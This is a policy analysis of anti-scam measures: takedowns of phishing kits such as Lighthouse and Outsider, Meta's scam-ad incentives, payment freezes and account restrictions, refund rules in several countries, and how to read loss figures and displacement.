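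A gang's profit depends more on the average removal time than on the median. Suppose each site costs $20 and earns $10 an hour, and hosting companies delete nine out of ten sites after an hour but miss the tenth for two days. The average site then lasts 5.7 hours and earns $57, so the gang makes an average of $37 per site even though nine out of ten lose money. A takedown service that advertises a median of one hour could therefore leave the business profitable, and would do better to find the sites it misses.

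The formula also assumes that earnings arrive at a steady rate, which they rarely do. A fake parcel site that would take $240 in a day, 80% of it in the first hour, covers its $20 cost in about six minutes, which is faster than any takedown process is likely to be. A fake investment platform may earn nothing for its first month while the gang wins the victim's trust, so removal after two weeks can still come before any payment. But the victim may follow the scammer to a new address, because they still trust the scammer after the takedown.

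CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that Outsider's customers paid as little as $88 a week for the kit. A site earning $10 an hour would cover that weekly fee in about nine hours. Gangs also pay for texts, stolen contact lists and staff, and they lose time setting up again after a takedown. If AI makes sites cheaper to produce, they will break even sooner.

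A removal after the break-even time still helps people. In the first example, each hour of delay costs victims another $10, whether or not the gang has covered its costs.

### The lawsuit against Lighthouse

Removing a software kit that many gangs use could hurt them all at once. In November 2025 Google sued the unnamed people behind Lighthouse, a Chinese kit that gangs used to send texts about unpaid tolls or late parcels and collect card details on fake sites. Google's *A dual strategy* claims that scams using Lighthouse harmed over a million people in more than 120 countries and stole between 12.7 million and 115 million cards in the United States. The wide range suggests Google had little idea how many cards were stolen.

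Google did not expect a trial. Its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, told Michigan Public (2025) that the goal was deterrence, and that a favorable ruling would give Google a legal basis for asking other companies to remove parts of Lighthouse's infrastructure.

Parts of Lighthouse went offline within days of Google's lawsuit. CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit* reports that its known Telegram channels disappeared and several of its domains stopped working. The operators told customers that someone had blocked their cloud server because of "malicious complaints" and that they hoped to restore it. Google announced that Lighthouse had shut down, but Silent Push was still tracking many live websites that used Lighthouse's code. *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse* (Lee, 2025)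 reports that a New York judge granted Google an injunction later that month.

Other kits were soon available. Three weeks after the shutdown, the blog Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Chinese phishing groups were promoting kits for fake online shops, and that scammers had registered thousands of domains in a week for sites offering T-Mobile customers fake reward points. In mid-December Google sued the group behind Darcula, accusing it of stealing nearly 900,000 card numbers (Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese ‘Darcula’ Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025)).

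By May 2026, Google's analysts were studying a dozen mature Chinese-language phishing services. The people who ran them regularly posted photos of their luxurious lives on Telegram, which suggests they were not deterred.

Outsider became Google's next large target. It had operated since July 2023, so it was an existing rival to Lighthouse rather than a successor. Google's count of 1.59 million Outsider addresses starts on 14 November 2025, about when Lighthouse went offline. Some Lighthouse customers may have switched to Outsider, but the figure can't show this without a count for the months before.

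In June 2026 Google sued Outsider's operators, and this time the FBI also acted, seizing the main administrative servers, an online shop, about $100,000 and thousands of domains that the gangs had registered through American companies. It also used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about the kit's customers, which, unlike deleting websites, could lead to arrests. The money was a small loss. At the lowest price, the kit's roughly 230 known buyers would together have paid about $20,000 a week, so the FBI took about five weeks of subscriptions.

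Three weeks after the FBI's announcement, Group-IB received a text that led to a fake website of Singapore's transport authority, built with Outsider. Within a month of the action, the firm had found more than 700 new examples of the kit in use. Mascellino calls them pages in one place and domains in another, and the estimated fall in activity depends on which is correct. Outsider had been producing about 17,000 pages a month, so 700 pages would be a fall of 96%. If they were domains, and the earlier 10,000 domains date from the same six months as the pages, the fall was about 60%. If the 10,000 had built up since 2023, there was no fall. The six-month period seems likelier, so the operation probably reduced Outsider's activity substantially, at least for a month.

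APWG (2026), an industry association that tracks phishing, counted 892,494 attacks worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 853,244 in the fourth, a fall of only 4% around the time of the Lighthouse suit. Closing Lighthouse therefore did not noticeably reduce phishing as a whole. Its own traffic could still have fallen sharply without much effect on these totals, which include email scams and every other kit.

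Google may get more from its lawsuits by using them to pressure the companies that host the kits' sites. Two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, hosted most of them. Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security firm SecAlliance, told Krebs on Security that Google could take a judgment to both companies and threaten to add them to the case if they refused to shut the sites down. The threat is more credible because both do business internationally.

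American hosts may matter more than their share of the sites suggests. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, told CyberScoop that most of the traffic to a similar group of scam domains went to the ones hosted at US internet addresses. If that also holds for the newer kits, removing the minority of sites hosted in the US could protect most potential victims.

### Why companies leave scams up

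A provider that removes scams spends staff time and sometimes loses an honest customer, while most of the harm from scams falls on other people. A registrar has already sold the domain by the time it receives a complaint. The two registrars that sold nearly all the scam domains in Whalebone's study could have acted earlier, because they were selling daily batches of names made of five random letters. They could not see the phone company's name at the sale, since the gang added it in front of each domain afterwards. A registrar could hold such a batch for checks before completing the sale.

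Companies are quicker to act when a scam damages them. Google found 107 Lighthouse templates that used its branding, and Outsider's sellers taught customers to build fake sites with Google's Gemini. In 2022 Meta told staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures in a way that fake romance profiles did not.

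Meta also earns money from scam advertisements. In the documents that Reuters saw, Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta calls the estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a better one. In another document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

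According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software's ratings were accurate, about 80 of every 100 advertisers it rated 80% likely to be fraudulent would be scammers, and all 100 could keep advertising. When the only options are banning and doing nothing, a 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. That ratio is hard to defend when the scammer may take somebody's savings and the business can appeal.

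Meta had a middle option of charging suspected scammers more for their advertisements. It says its tests of this showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Raising the price is better than doing nothing, and it raises the gang's costs much as a takedown does. But Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement that still runs.

In early 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Meta says this figure was a projection, not a hard limit.

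The clearest evidence that effort matters comes from Meta's business in China, where companies buy advertisements aimed at people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams, gambling and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

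Meta says that user reports of scam advertisements fell 58% in 18 months and that it removed 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but some users may have stopped reporting because Meta ignored them. The number removed means little without knowing how many people saw the advertisements before Meta removed them.

Fines have been too small to outweigh the revenue from scam advertisements. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over them, but the ones with the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months.

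## Freezing payments and assigning the loss

Taking down the fake Northgate site and the caller's number doesn't return the £9,400 that the gang took from Helen Marsh. The money has to pass through at least one other bank before the gang can spend it, and that bank can hold it if someone alerts it in time. If nobody does, legal rules determine whether Helen, a bank or another company bears the loss.

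### From a report to a frozen account

Suppose Helen becomes suspicious after the call and phones Northgate. Northgate cannot take the money back itself, because it is now in a mule account at another bank. It sends that bank a recall request to hold the money and return it. The receiving bank may hesitate, since the mule is its own customer and could sue if the request is mistaken. The FBI therefore advises American victims to ask their bank for an indemnity letter as well, which protects the receiving bank against such a claim.

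An official request to freeze a payment can succeed after private ones fail. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes home buyers who sent $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success. The buyers then filed a complaint with the FBI, whose Recovery Asset Team asked the bank to freeze the money. The bank confirmed that the full sum was still in the account and on hold.

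Mules usually send the money on. If the first bank tells the FBI's team where it went, the team asks the next bank to freeze it. For money that has gone abroad, the team works through the US Treasury and FBI staff posted overseas. Money from account takeovers is harder to freeze because the thief can send 50 or more transfers to different banks at once.

The table shows why hours matter, using invented times and amounts for Helen's money.

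| Time | What happens | Left in the first mule account | Left in any bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:40 | Helen's payment arrives | £9,400 | £9,400 |
| 13:15 | The mule sends £5,000 to a second bank | £4,400 | £9,400 |
| 13:50 | The mule sends £4,400 to a third bank | £0 | £9,400 |
| 14:30 | A second mule turns the £5,000 into cryptocurrency for the gang | £0 | £4,400 |
| 16:00 | A third mule withdraws £500 in cash | £0 | £3,900 |
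| 09:00 next day | The third mule turns the rest into cryptocurrency | £0 | £0 |

If Helen reports the scam at 15:00, banks can still save £4,400 by tracing and freezing the money beyond the first account, whereas freezing only that account would save nothing.

An exchange can freeze cryptocurrency in a wallet it controls, but stolen cryptocurrency is less likely to be frozen than ordinary money. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims lost S$65.5 million in cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026, and police froze S$8 million (12%). They froze S$89.7 million of ordinary money, or 26% of the other losses. Both rates are rough, since some of the frozen cryptocurrency may have started as a bank transfer. Some victims hand cash, gold or luxury watches to a courier, which leaves no receiving bank to ask for a freeze.

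A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to a mule account after receiving an email with false payment instructions. The FBI's team had the account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the gang had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

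Singapore's police are trying to find mule accounts before anyone reports them. In a trial, they gave banks the details of known scam accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Since July 2026 the police have also been able to stop known mules from using the national digital identity to open new bank accounts.

### How much money freezes stop

Published success rates run from 3% to 58%, mostly because they divide by different things.

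| Programme and period | Money stopped | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Recovery Asset Team, 2025 | $679 million | $1.16 billion in the cases the team took up | 58% |
| FBI Recovery Asset Team, 2025 | $679 million | $20.9 billion in all losses reported to the FBI | 3% |
| Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, 2025 | About S$140 million | S$913 million in all reported scam losses | 15% |
| Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, first half of 2026 | S$97.7 million | S$410.6 million in all reported scam losses | 24% |
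| India's 1930 helpline, first half of 2026 | Rs 2,969 crore | About Rs 11,250 crore, half of the 2025 losses | About 26% |

The 58% that the FBI advertises covers 3,900 incidents with an average of about $298,000 at stake. The team presumably took up cases in which there was still money to freeze, so the figure overstates how well freezing works in general. The 3% is too low, because the total includes money transferred months before anyone complained. A fairer comparison would use only bank transfers that victims reported within, say, two days, but none of these programmes publishes that figure.

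The 2025 figures for Singapore come from the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) and The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The share rose by more than half in the next six months, although one large freeze could change a total of this size.

India's government publishes a running total of the money saved through its helpline for reporting online fraud. The total was Rs 8,189 crore (a crore is ten million) from 2021 to the end of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025*, and Rs 11,158 crore by the end of June 2026, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*. The 26% in the table divides the increase since December by half of the Rs 22,495 crore that Indians reported losing in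 2025, which assumes that losses continued at the 2025 rate. Dividing the whole total by the 2025 losses would give 50%, but that would compare five years of savings with one year of losses.

Hong Kong, Malaysia, Thailand and South Korea belong to FRONTIER+, a police network of 14 jurisdictions. In the first half of 2026, ten members seized about S$207 million from over 101,000 frozen accounts. The average was around S$2,000 an account, which suggests that many were nearly empty by the time police froze them. The announcement does not include the losses behind those seizures, so the share seized cannot be calculated and compared with the others.

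Singapore's police also point out that "recovered" in their figures means frozen, not returned to victims. Returning the money can be complicated. Suppose a mule account received £9,400 from Helen and then £5,600 from somebody else, and the bank froze the last £3,000. Sharing that in proportion to the two deposits would give Helen £1,880. If the bank assumed that money leaves an account in the order it arrived, she would get nothing. In *Building a More Comprehensive Framework Against Scams*, Giam, an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, asked the government how it planned to return such money and proposed a fund for victims.

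### Warning victims before they pay again

Many victims would keep paying if nobody told them about the scam. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. The bureau estimates that this saved them $225.9 million, an average of about $60,000 each.

In some cases it is fairly clear what the victim would otherwise have paid. One victim was cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings, and another was selling her house to invest $500,000. Others may have had little left to send, or may have been about to discover the scam when they tried to withdraw their "profits". The agents also referred 38 people for suicide intervention, a benefit not included in the savings figure.

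In the first half of 2026, Singapore police and partner banks sent over 11,700 texts to more than 9,180 scam victims, and they say this averted losses of S$99.5 million. That is about S$10,800 a person, eight times the median loss in a Singapore scam but less than half the average. The figure is plausible if the software used to identify victims mostly finds people in the middle of large scams. *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) describes a two-month operation that averted over S$38 million, or about S$63,000 per attempt. The gap between the two averages suggests that the result depends heavily on whom the police count. Adding these savings to the money frozen and dividing by reported losses would be misleading, because the averted payments never became losses.

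### Restricting a victim's own account

Some victims don't believe the warning. In Singapore, police can then order banks to restrict the victim's accounts and credit under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025. Police must have reason to believe that the person is likely to give money to a scammer, and the order must be necessary to protect them. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, so the restrictions can last about six months. The person can apply to use their money for living expenses.

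One objection to freezing payments is that adults are entitled to make bad decisions with their own money. Poa (2025), an opposition member of parliament who supported the bill overall, raised it in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*. She proposed letting people opt out in person after compulsory counselling and a 30-day wait. The wait would prevent a scammer from coaching a victim through the opt-out on the day of a payment. But someone who opted out would have no protection if a scammer deceived them two years later.

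In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) replied for the government that the order was a temporary last resort. Police first try to persuade the victim, often through relatives, and a person who still wants to pay after the final renewal may do so and bears the responsibility. A stronger reply is that someone who believes she is moving her savings to a safe account has not chosen to give them to a thief, so stopping the payment does not go against her wishes.

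That reply works only when the police are right about the scam, and the law leaves this judgement entirely to them. A senior officer approves the order, and the Commissioner of Police's decision on any appeal is final. Letting an independent body hear appeals would meet much of the objection, and it would add little work because there are so few orders. Sun expected five to ten a month, but police issued only 18 in the first year. Police may be persuading most people without an order, or they may be hearing about few of the people who need one.

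The orders also affect people other than the victim. Banks told the government that they could not yet exempt regular bill payments or joint accounts that need every holder's consent, so a husband can lose access to a joint account because a scammer has deceived his wife. In practice the hardship seems manageable. According to *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, police had issued twelve orders by February 2026 and allowed withdrawals for daily expenses in ten cases, while nobody requested them in the other two.

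The bill Fawzi was debating in September 2026 adds orders that disable online accounts and limit services. Fawzi is more worried about an older power that lets a police inspector freeze an account with no maximum period. Strict limits on the new orders would mean little if police could use the old power instead. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) asked the government to publish the number of orders, errors and appeals every year, which would let outsiders see how often police make mistakes.

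Customers can also restrict their own accounts. About 589,000 people in Singapore have used a feature called Money Lock to block online transfers from nearly S$49 billion of savings. This raises no objection about autonomy, but it protects only people who set it up in advance. Companies working with the American Threat Disruption Center can also pause a victim's payments, according to officials quoted by Greig. These companies act under their own terms of service, so a customer's protection against a mistaken pause depends largely on a contract, whereas Singapore has a statute with a time limit.

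### Who pays when the money is gone

Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud such as Helen's. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), describes the rule. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000. It can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough, for example by ignoring a warning, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

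The rule leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts, so official refund figures differ depending on which scams they count. According to the PSR (2026), victims got back 89% of the money lost to reimbursable scams in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% because it also counts many scams that the rule doesn't cover. By its measure, the share was 54% before the rule.

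Australia makes companies pay only if they have failed in a duty. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and the government applied it to banks, phone companies and some digital platforms in May 2026. The framework gives victims little practical help until March 2027. Companies had to join a common complaints body by 1 September 2026, but most of the duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the regulator that supervises the banks. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that the complaints body will begin hearing scam cases that month.

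The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that penalties will reach A$50 million per contravention and that victims will be able to sue for damages. The Australian government has also proposed automatically refunding verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. In Singapore, about 57% of cases involve less than S$2,000, but together they account for under 5% of the money lost. If Australian losses follow a similar pattern, automatic refunds would settle most complaints for a small share of the money lost and leave the larger ones to the complaints body.

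Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, also assigns losses by fault. If a bank fails in a listed duty, such as alerting customers to transactions, it pays for the resulting phishing loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to filter scam texts properly, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim pays. The framework covers only payments that the victim did not authorise, and in the first half of 2026 victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams. Malaysia has taken a similar approach to electronic wallets. The Star's *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days* (2026) reports that providers that have not put the central bank's safeguards in place must refund victims in full.

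EU law has long required refunds for unauthorised payments unless the customer was grossly negligent, but not for most authorised ones. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules under which a bank must refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the bank.

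Helen would fare very differently under these rules.

| Rules | Who would pay for Helen's £9,400 |
|---|---|
| Britain | Northgate and the first mule's bank, half each, less up to £100 |
| Australia, from March 2027 | Any bank, phone company or platform that broke a duty; otherwise Helen |
| Singapore | Helen, because she made the transfer herself |
| EU, under the 2025 agreement | Northgate, because the caller posed as her bank |

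### Whether liability prevents scams

A company that bears the losses from scams has a reason to prevent them. Suppose a bank can spend £1 million on software that keeps £3 million of stolen money out of its mule accounts. Before October 2024, a British bank would have saved nothing, because the victims were other banks' customers. Now it could save up to £1.5 million in refunds.

Frontier Economics finds that this incentive probably worked. In the year after the rule began, the monthly value of authorised scams through Britain's instant payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule mattered is that the five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut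 theirs by 23% or less. Banks also said in interviews that the rule had prompted or sped up their spending on controls.

Some of that pattern would appear even without the rule, because unusually high or low rates tend to drift back towards the average. Among the five firms whose own customers had sent scammers the least, results ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise, which looks much like drift. But chance is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five of the worst receivers. The rule probably reduced scams, though it is uncertain by how much.

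The net gain is smaller than the £73 million fall. Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims, which leaves £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics also estimates £18 million of savings on scams that victims had not yet reported, and a £39 million rise in scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused that whole rise, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators think the true figure is higher because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That is reasonable, but they could not measure this effect.

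So far there is no sign in Britain that refunds make people less careful, which is the usual argument against them. Banks reject only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was careless, and 0.5% because the customer invented the scam. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, since banks say carelessness is hard to prove. A bigger problem is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. People cannot become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so the argument can't be properly tested until more of them know.

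Refunds may also fail to cover some of the worst losses. A British victim must report a scam within 13 months, but a firm that represents victims found that investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light. Because of this delay, Frontier Economics could not say whether investment scams had fallen.

Another complaint is that the British rule makes banks pay while the phone companies and platforms that carried the scam pay nothing, however little they did to stop it. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed made this argument, and the banks have an obvious interest in it, but it is largely right, since Northgate saw nothing of Helen's scam until she made the payment. Australia's framework spreads duties across all three sectors, but this leads to arguments about which company failed. Britain's rule gets money to victims within days because nobody has to settle that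 question first. To combine the two approaches, the bank could refund the victim at once and then claim a share from any phone company or platform that broke its duties, much as the EU plans for platforms. Such claims would need evidence like the data the PSR says it will publish at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

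## Whether national losses fell and where scammers moved

Frontier Economics judged Britain's refund rule by how much money scammers took. Few anti-scam programmes do this, and most publish counts of their own work instead. In the first half of 2026, for example, the Singapore Police Force disrupted 47,500 phone lines, 37,500 WhatsApp lines and 52,200 websites. These activity counts record what police and companies did, but not outcomes for the public, such as how many people lost money and how much they lost.

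Australian phone companies blocked 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, yet Australians' reported losses rose 7.8% that year. Losses might have risen more without the blocking, but the number of blocked calls and texts doesn't show whether they would have.

### How losses can change on paper

Loss figures can also be unreliable. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) describes an extreme case. In 2025, Netsafe, an online safety charity, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated that New Zealanders had lost NZ$3 billion to scams in a year. Their 2026 estimate was a sixth of that, although the share of adults who had come across a scam hardly changed, from 82% to 83%.

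The difference came from the questionnaire. In 2026, people had to pick a type of scam from a detailed list before they answered questions about losses, and they had to confirm any large amount. The researchers also discarded contradictory answers and any loss larger than a household's yearly income that had no credible explanation. The share of people reporting a loss fell from 22.5% (225 of 1,000) to 7.6% (90 of 1,180), and the average loss halved.

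The new method is better, but the estimate is still based on 90 people, and its 95% range is NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million. Estimates from two surveys of this size would have to differ by more than half before anyone could rule out chance.

The number of official fraud reports can also change when the amount of fraud does not. In England and Wales, UK Finance passed around a million fraud reports to the national reporting service in the year to June 2026, 79% more than in the previous year. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) attributes the rise mainly to greater engagement with UK Finance's members. In the United States, robocall complaints to the Do Not Call registry rose by about 44% in 2025, judging by totals that Altwlkany and colleagues collected, while the estimated number of scam and telemarketing calls rose 15.6%.

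A single victim's loss can also turn a fall in total losses into a rise. Singaporeans' losses to people impersonating their friends or colleagues on social media rose 71% in the first half of 2026, to S$3.9 million. One case accounted for S$2.1 million, and without it losses would have fallen by about a fifth.

Victims who never notice a scam don't appear in any of these figures. In New Zealand, 49% of victims learned of the scam only when a bank, relative or somebody else told them, up from 37% a year earlier.

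### Four countries' figures

| Place | What the figures cover | How they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Losses reported to five bodies, less known duplicates | A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.03 billion in 2024, A$2.18 billion in 2025 |
| Singapore | Losses reported to police | S$1.1 billion in 2024, S$913 million in 2025 |
| England and Wales | All fraud against individuals, estimated from interviews | 3.2 million incidents in the year to March 2024, 4.5 million in the year to June 2026 |
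| United States | Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion in 2024, $20.9 billion in 2025 |

The figures cover different things, so they can't rank the countries, but each can be compared with its own past.

**Singapore** has the best evidence that losses fell. Scam cases fell 27.6% in 2025 and 14.4% in the first half of 2026, each compared with a year earlier, and losses fell about 18% in both periods. Without business email compromise, where losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million, the fall in losses in the first half of 2026 would have been about 27%. But losses are falling from a peak, and in the first half of 2026 they were still 20% higher than in the first half of 2022 and 33% higher than in the first half of 2023.

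**Australia's** reported losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, then rose by A$157 million in 2025. About A$42 million of the rise came from reports to the regulator ASIC, which had simplified its online form and received many reports from overseas victims of a single scheme. The banks' exchange also stopped disclosing which banks supply its data, so the anti-scam centre can't tell whether a new contributor raised the total. Actual losses may therefore have been closer to flat in 2025.

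The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveys people whether or not they reported a scam. It estimated that 596,600 Australians experienced one in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. But the number of reports involving a loss rose 11% in 2025. The two periods overlap by only six months, so the number of victims could have fallen and then risen.

The figures for 2026 depend on which reports are included. Losses reported to Scamwatch fell 17% in the first quarter, but the National Anti-Scam Centre warned against reading much into one quarter. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* reports that first-half losses reported to Scamwatch and ReportCyber, which takes reports to police, totalled A$554.1 million. This total rose 1% from a year earlier, while the number of reports fell 11%.

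Scamwatch's share of reported losses was A$156.6 million, about 10% below the roughly A$174 million that the National Anti-Scam Centre recorded for the first half of 2025. Losses reported to police must therefore have risen by about 6%. Michael West Media's *Fast-evolving online scams fleece millions from Aussies* (2026) gives only the Scamwatch figures, which show a fall of about 11% by late August.

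British fraud figures are rising, but they are a poor measure of scam calls and texts. The Office for National Statistics survey recorded 11% more fraud in the year to June 2026, mostly because of a rise in bank and credit account fraud, which often involves stolen card details. In the same survey for the year to March 2025, 79% of incidents involved no contact between offender and victim. Where there was contact, it began with a phone call in 39% of cases and a text in 4%. Calls and texts therefore started only about 9% of all incidents, or roughly 380,000 a year.

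The true share is probably higher, because victims don't always connect a text with the fraud that follows. If the gang had quietly used Helen Marsh's card details a week after she typed them into the fake site, she might have told an interviewer that nobody had contacted her.

Banks' figures are similar. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%, and that confirmed cases rose 11% to 4.06 million. Each case is a card or account, not a person (UK Finance, 2026), so one victim with three cards can be counted three times.

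Authorised fraud, the kind Helen suffered, rose 19% in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026). Frontier Economics found a 21% fall, but it compared the first year of the refund rule with 2023 and counted only payments through Britain's instant payment system, so both findings may be right.

The previous British fraud strategy aimed to cut fraud by 10% from its 2019 level. The government missed that target, and its new strategy does not set a numerical target, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government's Latest Fraud Prevention Strategy Examined in New Report*. The Home Office says fraud fell slightly between 2019 and 2023, but bank and credit account fraud then rose 36% in two years.

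American losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, but most of the total has little to do with the phone. Investment fraud is the largest part. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing, the category closest to fake calls and texts, stayed at about 191,000. The FTC, which collects its own reports, recorded $1.1 billion lost to phone fraud in 2025, equal to about 5% of the FBI's total. Scam calls could therefore have halved or doubled without much visible effect on the FBI's figure.

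### How to recognise displacement

Even a real fall in one kind of scam may only mean that gangs have switched to another. Displacement is a shift of scam activity to another channel, method, country or victim group after someone imposes a control. A control can also reduce scams it did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, a gang that loses its phone numbers may give up altogether and abandon fake websites that nobody had touched.

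Suppose a control targets phone scams, and online scams are the likely alternative. The share of the prevented phone losses that moved online is

D = (B − B₀) / (A₀ − A)

where A and B are the actual phone and online losses after the control, and A₀ and B₀ are what they would have been without it. If D is 0, nothing moved. If D is 1, all of it moved, and a negative D means that the control reduced online losses too.

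Australia's Scamwatch figures show why D is hard to measure. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to scams that began with a phone call fell from A$107.2 million to A$72.5 million, while losses to scams that began online rose from A$130.1 million to A$158.5 million. The table is based on the assumption that phone losses would otherwise have stayed level.

| Growth in online losses without any control on calls | Share of phone losses that moved online |
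|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | −12% (the control reduced online losses too) |

Nobody knows which row is right, so the same figures can support a story of almost complete displacement or none at all.

Call blocking also probably did not cause most of the fall in phone losses. The number of people who reported losing money to a phone scam fell only 7.7%, from 2,179 to 2,012, while their average loss fell from about A$49,000 to A$36,000. Blocking calls should mainly reduce the number of victims, not the amount each one loses. Banks' checks on large payments, or fewer very large cases, would explain the pattern better.

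Reports of scam texts fell 62% in the same year, but losses from them rose from A$14.0 million to A$17.9 million. The centre attributes the rise to several large losses in job, investment and phishing scams. Filters may be stopping the mass texts that fool few people while missing the ones that lead to a long conversation.

### Where scammers moved

In the Philippines, scam texts fell from 6.2 million to 823,000 in 2025 and scam calls fell from 611,000 to 477,000, according to the company behind Whoscall, a caller-identification app. GMA News' *SMS scams drop 86.6% in 2025; scammers shift to making calls* (2026) gives these figures. The company reported that scammers had shifted from texts to calls, though its count of calls also fell.

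Altwlkany and colleagues cite another report of a 78% rise in scam calls there in the third quarter of 2025. If that report used the same data, there must have been very few calls in the second quarter, because Whoscall's third-quarter figure of 62,390 was a third of the average for the first two quarters. The annual figures don't show scammers moving from texts to calls.

The evidence that scammers changed how they send texts is better. Whoscall counted almost twice as many scam texts in the fourth quarter as in the third, and attributes the rise to fake base stations. One would expect gangs to turn to these as carriers' filters improved.

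The share of fraud calls to people in Japan that came from abroad rose from about 70% in 2024 to about 80% in the first half of 2025. Losses to phone and social media fraud in that half-year reached a record ¥59.7 billion, 2.6 times the amount a year earlier.

Domestic gangs may have stayed even as the foreign share of calls rose. If losses were split between domestic and foreign callers in the same proportions as calls, losses to domestic calls would have risen from ¥30 to ¥52 for every ¥100 lost in total a year earlier. Foreign calling would then have added to domestic fraud rather than replaced it. Losses may not follow calls so closely, but the figures fit this explanation at least as well as one in which domestic gangs moved abroad.

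In Singapore, scams that impersonate government officials rose 123.6% in 2025 while scams as a whole fell. In the first half of 2026 they fell too, from 1,772 cases to 1,363, along with job and phishing scams. The 2025 rise looks like a switch to a more profitable method, since the average victim of a fake official loses about S$67,000, 31 times as much as the average victim of an online shopping scam. But if gangs had simply been switching, these cases should have kept rising as the others fell.

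Platform figures suggest that any displacement in Singapore was small. The Singapore Police Force reports that scams on TikTok rose 37.8% in 2025 while they fell on every other major platform. Based on the rate in early 2025, the TikTok rise was around 800 cases, while scams and cybercrime together fell by nearly 14,000 that year. TikTok cases then fell 16% in the first half of 2026.

Cases on the marketplace Carousell rose by 227 in the same period, but the growing popularity of collectible cards may explain that, since scams involving Pokémon cards rose by 326 across all platforms. Cases that began with a phone call halved, and cases on messaging apps fell slightly, so scammers do not seem to have moved from calls to messages.

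The rise in business email compromise could mean that gangs are moving from individuals to companies. Losses to it rose by S$37.8 million in the first half of 2026, while all other losses fell by S$127 million. Even if displacement caused the whole rise, it would have offset only about 30% of the fall.

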